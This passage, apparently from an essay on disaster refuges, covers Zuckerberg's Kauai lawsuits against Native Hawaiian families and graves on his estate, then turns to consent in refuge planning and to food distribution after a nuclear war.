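On Kauai, Native Hawaiian families hold inherited rights to small plots within land that Zuckerberg bought. In 2016 he sued to establish ownership, using a type of lawsuit that can force a disputed plot to auction. Wilkins (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Used Shell Companies to Bully Native Hawaiians*, says the suits involved more than 100 families and eight acres. Zuckerberg withdrew them after a public backlash, according to VnExpress' *Mark Zuckerberg adds 1,000 acres to Hawaii estate*.

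Zuckerberg's land also contains at least two graves, those of Julian Ako's great-grandmother and her brother. The Inertia's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Growing Kauai Estate Is Built on a Burial Ground* reports that Ako could visit only after months of talks with Zuckerberg's team. Zuckerberg's spokesperson told The New Daily (2025) that the burial site had been fenced off and maintained since its discovery, and that most of the ranch is used for farming and conservation. The reports do not connect the graves to the underground shelter. In October 2026, Native Hawaiian groups petitioned the state to amend 27 rules to give descendants an active part in decisions about ancestral remains, according to Big Island Now's *Native Hawaiian nonprofits work to update state rules* (2026).

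Refuge planners have a reason to keep locations secret, since desperate people could besiege a refuge if they knew where it was. But planners could still publish who pays, how they choose occupants and what rights those occupants would have. People who live on the land or have claims to it would need to know more, and to be able to refuse. Uncontacted peoples, whom some researchers count as unplanned refuges, cannot consent. The only acceptable way to include them in such plans is to keep outsiders off their land, a protection they need anyway.

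Poorer countries have some voice through the United Nations, whose General Assembly set up the panel now studying the effects of nuclear war. The panel can describe a famine but has no power to decide who would receive grain. Jehn finds that researchers have hardly begun to study how trade and cooperation could continue after a nuclear war, and warns that many think tanks working on nuclear war have potential conflicts of interest. Countries that depend on imported food would do better to negotiate supply agreements now, while exporters still want their business.
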